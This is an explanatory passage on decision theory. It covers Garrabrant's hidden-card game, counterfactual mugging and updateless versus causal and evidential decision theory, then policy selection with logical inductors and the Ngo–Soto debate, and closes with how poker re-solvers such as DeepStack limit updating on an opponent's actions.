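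Suppose A has a low card. If A shows it, B says 0 and A loses nothing. If A hides it and B knows that A always hides cards, B says 1/2 and A loses 0.25. Showing the card is better at this point. But if A's policy is to show low cards, B can infer that any hidden card is high. A then loses 1 with every high card, an average of 0.50 per game, compared with 0.25 if A always hides the card.

No policy does better than always hiding. B's estimates are correct on average, so they average 1/2 whatever A does. The average of their squares is therefore at least 1/4, and it equals 1/4 only if B always says 1/2. (*Counterfactual Mugging*, a reference page that lists this game as a variant, ends its summary by saying that A would do better on average by always showing a low card, which is the wrong way round.)

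Always hiding isn't part of an equilibrium, because A would gain by showing every low card if B's replies stayed the same. A therefore needs to be able to commit to hiding low cards, or to be a player who B can predict will hide them. In a two-player zero-sum game, commitment gives no such advantage, because the minimax theorem guarantees the same value without it.

Counterfactual mugging, the thought experiment that gives the page its name, makes the conflict even starker. A perfect predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000 if it would have paid on tails. A policy of paying is worth

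$$\tfrac12\cdot 10{,}000-\tfrac12\cdot 100=4{,}950$$

dollars in advance, but once the coin has landed tails, paying just costs $100. Updateless decision theory recommends paying. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, recommends refusing, and so does evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about its outcome. According to *Counterfactual Mugging*, people generally agree that an agent should commit to paying if it gets the chance beforehand. They disagree about what it should do if it hasn't.

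Poker programs work out a strategy for every hand they could hold, not only the one they have, and so avoid a mistake much like showing the low card. But the safety theorem for zero-sum games does not cover Garrabrant's game or Omega's offer, where the best plan requires an agent to accept a certain loss on one branch to do better on another.

### How early to fix the plan

An agent that keeps to an early plan has to decide how much to learn before making it. In one variant of counterfactual mugging, Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. If the agent has already calculated the digit, it is no longer uncertain about the outcome when it plans, but if it plans before it has thought much, it may choose a foolish plan.

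*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017) proposes an agent that uses a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. After a short run, the agent uses these early beliefs to choose a policy, which is a program that takes the beliefs from a much longer run as input and returns an action. The agent can therefore use what it learns later, but only in the way that seemed best given its early beliefs.

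If the long run lasts n steps, the short one lasts f(n), which could be as small as log n. With enough time, the agent learns to pay Omega if the digit is too hard to calculate in f(n) steps. If f grows more slowly, this works for easier digits too, but the agent takes longer to arrive at sensible policies. The post describes policy selection as "just a dirty trick" and offers no principle for choosing f. It also includes a proof sketch suggesting that, for any f, the method fails in a puzzle called Troll Bridge, where the agent convinces itself not to cross a safe bridge.

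In a comment on the post, the researcher Richard Ngo suggested adding another stage, in which still earlier beliefs decide how to use the early ones. Martín Soto replied that extra stages don't remove the trade-off between choosing before learning enough and choosing after learning too much. To avoid both errors in general, an agent would have to know in advance which information to ignore. It could know this only if it had already thought about that information or had lucky starting beliefs. Soto concluded that no general solution exists, and that researchers should look instead for choices that work well in the situations agents meet.

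This objection seems right about updatelessness in general, but it has less force in poker, where the rules make clear which information is safe to update on. A program can safely update on its own cards and the shared cards, because the deal doesn't depend on its strategy. It can also keep calculating. It has to be careful only when inferring the opponent's hand from their actions, because the opponent chose those actions and can change them. In this sense, a safe re-solver is updateless only about the opponent's choices. DeepStack's rules for carrying information forward follow this division, since they change nothing after the opponent acts.

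The blueprint still raises a version of Soto's problem. A program that stops computing its blueprint too early has to work within limits that reflect the blueprint's mistakes. If there is time, computing the blueprint for longer before play improves those limits, and the program loses no strategic advantage by doing so, as it would by calculating Omega's digit.
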